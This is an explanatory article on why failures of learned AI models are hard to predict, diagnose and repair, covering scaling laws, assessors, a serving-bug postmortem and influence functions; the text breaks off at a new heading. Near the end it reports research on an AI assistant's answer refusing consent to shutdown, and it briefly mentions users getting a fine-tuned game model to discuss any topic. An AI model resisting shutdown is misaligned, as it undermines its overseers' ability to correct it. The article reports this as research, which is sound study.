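# Predicting and Repairing Learned AI Models, and What Happens to Prompts When Models Are Retrained

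## What predicting and repairing a learned system involves

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and used as the base for many applications. The best-known kind is the large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Chatbots, coding assistants and many programs that sort company mail run on such models. A foundation model's behavior comes from a training procedure, not from rules that someone wrote out. The procedure sets a very large number of numerical values, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

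Like the users of any machine, people who depend on a model need some idea of when it will fail, a way to find out why it failed, and a way to fix it. All three are harder with a learned model than with ordinary software. The company that runs the model may also replace the weights, which can change the effect of a fix that used to work.

### A program with lines and a model with weights

An online shop might refund purchases within 30 days of delivery. In an ordinary program, one line of code compares the days since delivery with 30. If a programmer typed "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", the program would refuse refunds requested on the thirtieth day. An engineer can find the comparison, correct it and rerun the tests. The code that calculates postage is unaffected, because programmers keep the parts of a program separate. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*,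 a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, credits strict boundaries between modules with making isolated changes easy.

Suppose the shop instead gives a language model its customers' emails and a copy of the refund policy. If the model refuses a customer on the thirtieth day, no line of code contains the faulty comparison. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, pointed out that a programmer gives a quantity a readable name, such as "last_character_typed", while the developers of a neural network can identify a parameter only by its position in the network. Marcus also cited a 2016 remark by Google's Peter Norvig that machine learning lacked the "incrementality, transparency and debuggability" of classical programming. At IBM, Shbita, Gentile and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging*, still called debugging language models a persistent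 challenge and attributed this to the models' "opaque and probabilistic nature". Because the models are probabilistic, the same email may get a refusal on one run and a refund on the next.

Ordinary software can be harder to repair than the refund bug suggests, though. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) examined 308 bugs in three conventional software packages used to train and run language models. Minimal code changes fixed 48% of them. Some of the others had symptoms that appeared far from their cause, or took a lot of resources to reproduce. Even with these bugs, however, there is a wrong line or setting for an engineer to find.

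### Where a model's behavior comes from, and who controls it

Training begins with random weights. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the procedure takes passages from an enormous body of text, has the model guess a missing or following piece, and measures the error with a number called the loss. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the step for a single weight, which in simplified notation is:

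new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the loss on the current example rises as wᵢ rises, and ε, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. Because gᵢ depends on the current values of all the other weights, the procedure never adjusts one weight independently of the rest. Stein and Raidl write about networks that learn from labeled examples, but pretraining a language model uses the same kind of step. After a great many steps, nobody can point to the weights that hold the refund rule, or say whether any particular group of weights holds it.

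Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as model answers to customers' questions. Retraining, in the broad sense, is any further or new training that changes the weights a deployed service uses, whether the provider calls the result an update or a new model.

While a model is answering customers, its weights normally stay fixed, and the prompt guides its behavior. A prompt is the text the model receives at run time, including instructions, examples and the user's input. It may include a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a provider or developer places before every conversation. The shop's system prompt might include the rule that customers can get refunds for 30 days, counting the thirtieth.

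Control is split among the provider, the application developer and the user. The provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, usually holds the weights and decides when to retrain. The application developer (here, the shop) writes its own system prompt, may be able to order some fine-tuning, and picks a model by name. Some names are snapshots, which refer to fixed weights, and others are aliases, which the provider can point at new weights. If the shop uses an alias, its handling of refunds may change even though its prompt has not. Using a snapshot prevents this until the provider retires it. The user controls only what he or she types. So the user is often the first to notice a failure, the shop has to answer for it, and only the provider can change the underlying weights. Developers who run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines decide for themselves when to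 change the weights, but they still cannot read them.

### Prediction, diagnosis and repair

Predicting failure means identifying in advance which inputs a model will get wrong. An average score is not enough for this. A shop may know that its model handles 97 of every 100 refund requests correctly without knowing which three it will get wrong.

Diagnosis means finding a cause whose removal would remove the failure. The cause may be in the training data, the weights, the wording of the prompt, or the conventional code around the model, and the symptom can look the same in each case.

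Repair means removing the failure and leaving the rest of the behavior alone. Most of the difficulty is in leaving the rest alone. Telling a model to approve every refund stops it from refusing refunds on the thirtieth day, but also makes it approve refunds it should refuse. Engineers call a loss of performance compared with the previous version a regression, and a repair that causes one elsewhere replaces one failure with another. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) sorts the known methods into further training, adjustment of selected weights, and the addition of new components to the network. These have worked on small and medium-sized networks. In large models, each representation is distributed across the network, so faults are hard to locate and an intervention often risks side effects on unrelated behavior. A developer without access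 to the weights has to change the prompt instead.

This section concerns people's ability to predict and repair models, though software may eventually provide some of the abilities people lack. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) reports that a language model selected effective repairs for controlled faults in a model's weights, though scripted methods did about as well under several conditions. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters repaired a damaged copy of itself, but smaller models of the same family failed. The experimenters had planted that damage, so there was a definite fault to find, whereas a model that misreads a refund policy may not have one.

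### Why full access is not enough

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates them. A company or state may keep the algorithm secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to read it, or the opacity may come from machine learning itself when it operates at scale. Burrell separated them because each calls for a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and hiring an engineer helps when the reader lacks training. Neither does much about the third, which affects even the provider's own engineers, who have all the model's weights.

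Size accounts for part of that third kind. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes systems that a competent person could understand in principle but not in practice, because they have too many connections to work through. Retraining makes this worse, because if a provider replaces a model within weeks or months, the new version may arrive before anyone has finished reviewing the old one.

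But size only partly explains why learned systems are hard to understand. A decision tree with a million branches is too big to take in, yet anyone can follow one case down it and read each test along the way. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) draws on the legal scholar Chesterman for this contrast and calls the opacity that remains in deep learning "natural opacity". *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) notes that a neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since one can write down every operation it performs. But people do not know which algorithm those operations amount to, because it took shape during training and was not designed by a programmer. Interpretability researchers try to recover such algorithms from the weights, with partial success.

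All of this concerns the difficulty of understanding how a trained model gets from an input to an output, which Stein and Raidl call prediction opacity. They distinguish it from learning opacity, which is not understanding how training unfolds and why it leads to the model it does. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), however, calls the training procedure transparent and only the finished model opaque, and notes that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program the central algorithm themselves.

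The two positions are closer than they look. Stein and Raidl grant that researchers can have the algorithm, settings, data and source code, and that these completely describe the process. But they deny that this description lets anyone anticipate the result, even roughly, without running the process. Their evidence includes an experiment in which changing the distribution of the random starting weights moved a network's test error by as much as 12%. In another, a change to one training image, too small to see, flipped the trained network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

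The experiments used image classifiers, some more than a decade old, and Stein and Raidl limit their argument to feed-forward networks that learn from labeled data. They also admit that what counts as a "small" change in the starting conditions is open to argument. The experiments therefore don't measure how unpredictable retraining a language model is. They do show that people can know how a model is trained and still be unable to predict the result. Similarly, a provider's engineers may understand every step of an update but be unable to say which customers' prompts will stop working.

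Some opacity is a choice, however. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against taking claims of inscrutability at face value, because decision-makers choose which algorithm to use, an explainable one often performs nearly as well, and useful disclosures are often feasible even for an opaque one. This is good advice for a date comparison, which belongs in ordinary code, but it helps less with a rambling email from an angry customer. As Sculley and colleagues noted, machine learning is needed exactly when people cannot effectively express the behavior they want in program logic alone.

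### Two kinds of debt

Technical debt is the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that building software in a hurry creates later. Sculley and colleagues applied it to machine learning, where they saw teams develop and deploy systems quickly and cheaply, then struggle to maintain them. The first reason they gave was entanglement. If a model uses input signals x₁ to xₙ and the typical values of x₁ change, training may change the weights of all the others. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect. They called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extended it to training settings and the selection of data. The paper draws on experience with working systems and contains no measurements, so "everything" is best taken as a warning, and one has to test how much of a model's behavior a given change affects.

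One of the paper's cases closely resembles the position of a developer who builds on someone else's foundation model. A system takes its input from a second model, which another team owns and updates. The second model's output has been slightly off for some time, and the first system has adapted to the error. When the other team corrects the error without notice, the first system gets worse. An improvement to a foundation model can harm a carefully tuned prompt in the same way. The paper's remedy was to keep a frozen copy of the input until someone had vetted the new version, although the copy could become stale and several versions had to be maintained at once. Snapshots offer developers a similar safeguard with similar drawbacks.

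In *Intellectual Debt*, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard (2019) described a different debt, which people incur when they use an answer before they know why it is right. He compared this to medicine. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Aspirin dates from 1897, but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995. In the meantime, patients sensibly took it because it worked. Zittrain argued that machine learning brings this practice to a seemingly unlimited number of fields.

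Without a theory of how a system works, it is hard to predict how it will handle unusual cases. Zittrain's example was a cat photograph that MIT students altered invisibly, causing Google's image classifier to label it guacamole. Interactions are also hard to predict. As people take more drugs whose mechanisms are unknown, someone has to test more combinations, and learned models that feed one another raise the same difficulty. Success makes these problems worse, because people stop checking an answer that keeps coming out right. In a version for the *New Yorker*, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), Zittrain urged readers to worry about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right".

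Computational reliabilism, a position in the philosophy of science that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses, holds that researchers may justifiably believe a system's results without knowing how it works inside, if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time. Patients justified taking aspirin in roughly this way during the 98 years when nobody could explain how it worked. Aspirin stayed the same molecule throughout, so each year of use added to the same record. A model's record of reliability belongs to one set of weights. Retraining changes those weights, and how much of the record carries over is unknown until somebody tests the new ones.

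### In what sense the ability is lost

Nobody has lost the ability to read a foundation model's weights, because nobody had it. What people lose is an ability they held over some existing process, at the point where a learned part replaces an engineered one. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) describes the mechanism: as organizations insert language models into administration, design and production, the models "displace surveyable steps", and the organizations then redesign the process around them. (The name in the title refers to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computations with more relevant steps than a human being can know.)

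The shop's old program had a line of code that any competent engineer could correct in an afternoon. The language model that replaced it handles badly written emails far better but has no such line. If the shop also deletes the old program and lets the engineer go, switching back will be expensive. How much the shop gives up depends on what it uses the model for. If the model only extracts the order number and the customer's request, and ordinary code still counts the days, the thirtieth-day mistake remains as easy to fix as before.

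## Why it is hard to predict when a model will fail

The refund shop can use tests to estimate how many of its next thousand emails the model will get wrong, but the tests help very little in predicting whether it will get a particular email wrong.

A model's average score on a test doesn't show which problems it will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored 79.8% on problems from a well-known American mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that score has to give the model the same 79.8% chance of solving each problem, from the easiest to the hardest. The score is also a poor guide to how the model will do on other mathematics tests, because it depends on the problems as well as the model.

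Even an average score can mislead if it comes from a single run. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment and ran each of them three times. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test items, would have ranked those models among the best if it had tested them only on a successful run.

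### What scaling laws predict

Developers can forecast one average remarkably well. It is the loss, the error that pretraining reduces. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a power law as the model gets bigger, as the training data grow, or as the developer spends more compute (the amount of calculation) on training. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The basic form of such a scaling law is:

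L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

Here C is model size, data or compute, and a is a constant that researchers fit to their measurements. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became, and α determines how quickly the loss approaches that floor. Moving L∞ to the left and taking logarithms gives:

log(L − L∞) = log a − α × log C

This is a straight line with slope −α. Developers can train a few small models, fit the line, and extend it to predict the loss of a large model before training it. The exponent is usually small. If α is 0.05, doubling C multiplies L − L∞ by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, which removes only 3.4% of the excess loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise puts the gain from each doubling of model size or data at a few percent. The slope also varies across experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local empirical model,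 not a universal theorem.

Customers care less about a model's loss than about whether it can add, write code or handle refunds, and those abilities need not improve smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early statement of this problem. One of its examples is OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On a broad test of knowledge where guessing earns 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

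A model's performance on a single task is harder to predict than its average loss. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. The loss averages over many kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. If three-digit sums made up one piece of text in 100,000, a model could go from getting them all wrong to getting them all right and barely change the average.

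An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody has thought to test for it. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* fine-tuned GPT-3 solely for fantasy role-playing, but Ganguli and colleagues report that players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic they liked.

Researchers have since tried to forecast scores on particular tasks, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. By contrast, *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a fairly simple formula that held across three orders of magnitude of training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained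 on the records of earlier models, because some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. The network's forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

Forecasts like these may well make the jumps of 2022 less surprising, but they are still forecasts of an average, now over a single task. A developer who correctly predicts that a model will score 80% on three-digit addition still does not know which sums it will get wrong.

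### What people expect a model to get right

Most users judge a model by trying it on a few things. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalize from what they see. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and literature to reasoning puzzles.

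For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers used a program to search for pairs that were more likely to change it. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict which pairs would change people's estimates with an AUROC of 0.81. This means that if one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't are chosen at random, BERT gives the first a higher score 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

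People were fairly consistent, but the models did not fail where people expected. Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a player held after a series of swaps in a soccer match. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

To estimate what such misjudgments cost, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models with a formula that, in slightly different notation, is:

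score = y × b + w × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is a person's belief that it will answer correctly, and w is the weight the person puts on wrong answers. Someone with weight w uses the model only when b is at least w/(1 + w). At w = 1 that threshold is 50%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569 after rescaling to a 0-to-1 range. At w = 99 the threshold is 99%, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind the far smaller Alpaca with 0.392. A cautious user would have trusted GPT-4 too readily on questions it got wrong. However, the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is narrow, and the scores use BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs, so nobody observed real users making these decisions.

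*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether errors fall mainly on items that people find hard. The study covered 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023. The items were additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as shortening an agenda. The study used 15 phrasings for each kind of item and rated every item's difficulty based on human expectations.

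The models got fewer items right as difficulty rose, so a person's sense of difficulty helps somewhat in predicting failure. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 on science questions was an exception, with almost perfect results up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest items. A model that can add 50-digit numbers might get 3913 plus 92 wrong, then get it right when the user rewords the request.

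Later models also declined to answer less often. Early models often produced text that was obviously not an answer, while those fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to give plausible wrong answers. They did not decline more often as the items got harder. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people, most of them not experts, to judge the models' outputs. The participants often accepted wrong answers as right. They judged reliably only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which take little effort to check.

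Those models are old now, and the study left out models that use elaborate reasoning techniques or external tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common such failures are. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, by contrast, found mistakes that a geneticist might well have predicted. The five models came close to a perfect score, and their mistakes clustered on questions that called for probabilistic reasoning or involved science that is still changing.

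However, multiple-choice questions are much tidier than customers' emails. In the genetics results, models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so using one model to check another may not catch its mistakes.

### Confidence scores and assessors

Developers can also try to predict errors with software. The simplest methods get a confidence score from the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a developer can use the probability of the chosen answer as the score or prompt the model to rate its own confidence.

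A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% should be correct. Researchers usually measure calibration error by sorting answers into bands by score and finding the gap in each band between the average score and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

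To show which answers are wrong, a confidence score has to be higher for correct answers than for errors, and good calibration does not guarantee this. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 items right, a score of 95% on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it separates errors from correct answers no better than chance.

Training can also damage calibration. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2024 that this happens with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Another drawback is that a developer must run the model before seeing its confidence, and many methods require access to the model's internals.

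An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether another model will succeed on an item. It is trained on a record of items that the other model got right and wrong. The *Nature* version of the *General Scales* study (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's own uncertainty predicted its success no better than outside assessors did. But assessors tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of items, because they may have learned quirks of the items they were trained on.

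The study describes each item by what it demands. The researchers wrote 18 scales, each from 0 to 5+, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of the natural sciences. Another number records how hard the answer is to guess. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers then ran 15 models on the items and defined a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

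GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and OlymMATH Hard are both supposed to test mathematical reasoning. One small DeepSeek model got 90.5% of GSM8K right but 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard. The model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K item has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the demands of OlymMATH Hard are around 4 and sometimes 5. Anyone who compared these demands with the model's abilities could have predicted that it would do much worse on OlymMATH Hard.

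To predict whether a model would succeed on a single item, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of the 15 models on the demand ratings. They compared this approach with two that used the text of the question instead. One used a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The table gives the AUROC of each approach, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate models.

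| Assessor works from | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Question text (word embeddings) | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the assessor trained on demand ratings separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned Llama, but it was better calibrated and took four seconds to train on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for Llama. On new material, it separated them better than Llama did. On entirely new benchmarks, the embedding assessor did slightly worse than chance, while the demand-based assessor's score for separating successes from failures fell to 0.75 and its calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.04, which is still low.

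OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, was harder to predict on new benchmarks than the average model. Its predictability fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.811 on new tasks and 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard items, and expect that broader training data would help. This is plausible but untested. If the explanation is right, the shortage matters more for models stronger than o1, because even fewer items would be hard for them.

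Microsoft's web page *ADeLe* gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 that the study reports for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are correct. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.83.

### What a warning signal catches

Suppose someone is checking 1,000 answers from a model, 950 of which are correct. A warning signal catches 60% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct answers.

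| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The signal flags 125 items, of which 30 are errors and 95 are correct, and it misses the other 20 errors. If staff check every flagged item and fix the errors, the error rate drops from 5% to 2%. Checking 125 items at random would have caught about six errors, so the signal helps staff find roughly five times as many with the same number of checks.

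This signal is about as good as the demand-based assessor was on new benchmarks. It ranks a random error and a random correct answer properly when it flags only the error, which happens in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of cases. In another 42% it flags both or neither, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75.

Whether that is good enough depends on what an error costs. A flagged item has a 24% chance of being wrong (30 in 125), so it is worth checking if an error costs more than about four times as much as a check. An unflagged item has a 2.3% chance of being wrong (20 in 875), so it is worth checking only if an error costs more than about 44 times as much as a check. Above that, the shop should check every item, and the signal saves no work. These thresholds assume that the staff recognize errors when they check, which many participants in the 2024 experiment failed to do.

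The signal becomes less useful as the model improves. If the model gets 990 items right and the signal works as before, it flags 6 errors and 99 correct answers. Staff then open 16 or 17 correct answers for every error, and could easily stop looking carefully.

### When a statistical forecast is enough

One could reasonably reply that people seldom need to know which item will fail. An insurer can do business without knowing which houses will burn down this year. The shop can likewise set aside money for the expected number of mistaken refunds, and a customer whom the model wrongly turns away can write again. For work like this, a measured error rate is enough. A calibrated score also lets the shop send doubtful emails to a person or a stronger model.

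The reply holds as long as no single error does much harm, errors are mostly independent, and they occur on items like those in the test. It fails when one error can do serious or irreversible harm, as a wrong dose of a drug can, even if the model makes such an error only once in a thousand cases.

The prediction also fails when errors come in batches. If the model misreads a phrase, and a popular website gives its readers a template containing that phrase, the shop may see a month's worth of errors in an afternoon. Customers who discover a wording that gets them an undeserved refund will use it again and tell their friends. The shop's measured error rate doesn't account for this, because it came from emails by people who weren't looking for the model's mistakes.

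Users can change the mix of problems a model gets without meaning any harm. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models that both handle arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. The stronger model would score at least as well on any fixed test. But someone who tries it may reasonably decide it is good at mathematics and give it all three kinds of problem. That person will see more errors than a user of the weaker model, who never asks it for calculus.

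Finally, when a provider replaces the model, an assessor trained on the old version's successes and failures may mispredict the new version's. Retraining the demand-based assessor takes seconds, but somebody first has to run the new model on thousands of items and grade its answers. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same demand scales to choose smaller sets of test items, which would reduce this work.

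## Why the cause of a failure is hard to find

Suppose the shop's model refuses a refund on the thirtieth day, even though its system prompt allows one. The refusal could come from chance in how the model samples its output, or from a fault in the software that runs the model. The prompt could be badly worded, or a search program could have added a passage from an old policy to it. The model could have learned the mistake during fine-tuning or pretraining. An engineer can check these possibilities one at a time, but every check has limits, and several require access that only the provider has.

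### Chance and the serving software

Software usually draws each token, a word or piece of a word, at random according to the model's probabilities, so the easiest check is to resend the same email many times. If the model refuses every time, bad luck isn't the explanation. A run of approvals is less informative, because a model that refuses this email 2% of the time still has a 36% chance of approving it 50 times in a row.

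A failure that comes and goes may also be due to the serving software, the ordinary code that passes requests to machines and picks the tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) documents one case in unusual detail. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. At first the company couldn't tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which found three separate bugs in the serving software.

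One was a routing error. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up messages, so some people had a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

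Another bug, a misconfiguration on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip, and this one had a fault that sometimes made the software drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the fault. In late August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also behaved differently when debugging tools were switched on.

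After 8 days, Anthropic rolled back the change that corrupted output. It deployed a fix for the routing error after 30 days, and the fix took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. It reversed the change behind the compiler bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and, after more complaints, for Claude Opus 3 on September 12. That day, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had identified the root causes. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution.

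Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups first. But it admits that its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

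A test can easily miss a bug like the routing error in its first weeks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the shop's model normally gets 5% of emails wrong, and a bug affects 0.8% of requests and causes errors in half of those. The error rate rises to about 5.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual level of statistical significance, the shop would need to grade roughly 48,000 emails from before the change and as many from after it.

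A better test is to run the same weights on different software or hardware. Anthropic's engineers wrote a small program that reproduced the compiler bug on the affected chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. The shop can't do this with a model it rents. At most, it can send the same emails through another company's cloud platform. The output corruption and the compiler bug didn't affect those platforms, and the routing error affected far fewer requests there.

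### The text the model received

If the refusal persists on software that works, the engineer can change the text the model receives, starting with any text that a search program supplied. If the model received last year's policy, with a 29-day limit, the engineer can substitute the current one and run the email again. Simple faults like this are worth ruling out early. The researchers interviewed for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) named poor or badly formatted input as one of the most common sources of failure.

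The engineer can also delete one instruction at a time from the prompt, which takes 20 tests for 20 instructions. But two instructions may cause the refusal only in combination, and 20 instructions form 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. Deleting a sentence also changes the context for everything after it. If the refusal disappears, the engineer has found an edit that works on this email, but may still not know why the model refused. If the prompt already contained the right policy and no reasonable wording helps, the engineer has to look at how the model was trained.

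### Tracing an answer to training data

An engineer can test whether fine-tuning contributed to the failure by giving the same email to the model from before fine-tuning. If that version approves the refund, fine-tuning probably played a part. But the test doesn't identify which examples were responsible, and an earlier version that hasn't learned to follow instructions may not give a usable answer.

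The direct way to test how one training example affects a model is to retrain the model without that example. Testing every example this way would take a separate training run for each, which is infeasible for a large model. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

Suppose training has found the weights that make the average loss as low as possible. If the engineer now counts one example, z, slightly less in that average, the lowest point moves a little, because z no longer pulls on the weights as strongly. The method estimates how far each weight would move, and then how much that movement would change the loss on the answer under investigation, z′. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give a formula that in simplified notation is:

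influence of z on z′ = g(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss on z rises as each weight rises, and g(z′) is the same list for the loss on the answer. H, the Hessian, lists how each slope of the average loss changes as each weight changes. A positive result means that removing z would make the answer less likely.

Suppose a model has a single weight. If the two gradients are 2 and 3 and H is 4, the influence is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. To estimate the effect of removing z, the engineer divides this by the number of training examples. With a million examples, the loss on the answer would rise by 0.0000015.

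The formula takes an enormous amount of computation when a model has many weights. H has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and the formula requires inverting it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to a model of this size using an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces H with much smaller matrices. In a test on a tiny model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that an older method called Arnoldi took about 120 times as much computation as EK-FAC for each pair of examples and gave poor estimates.

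The method also needs a gradient for every training passage it considers. Grosse and colleagues reused each gradient for dozens of queries but could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids these gradients. It trains the model slightly away from the answer, and also slightly toward it, and looks for training passages whose loss changes.

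In one of the answers that Grosse and colleagues investigated, an AI assistant said it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the model with 52 billion, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a passage about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Influence was generally spread over many passages. The shop's refusal could likewise reflect many return policies, each with little influence by itself.

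Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right data. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed the sentences that mentioned both names and some that mentioned only one. They trained one model on all the data and another on what remained, and kept the facts that only the first model had learned. On average, at most 35% of the method's ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both names. With models trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%. For grammar, the best figure was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which a simple keyword search found every time.

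Most of the other highly ranked sentences had some connection to the answer. With one version of the method, 66% of the top ten for Wikipedia facts mentioned just one of the two names. Such sentences may have helped the model learn the fact. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models could often get a fact right without them. Sindlinger and colleagues used small GPT-2-type models and trained each only once, so the percentages may not hold for a commercial model. An engineer who wants to trace a refusal to one document still has reason to be wary of the method.

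### Tracing the computation inside the model

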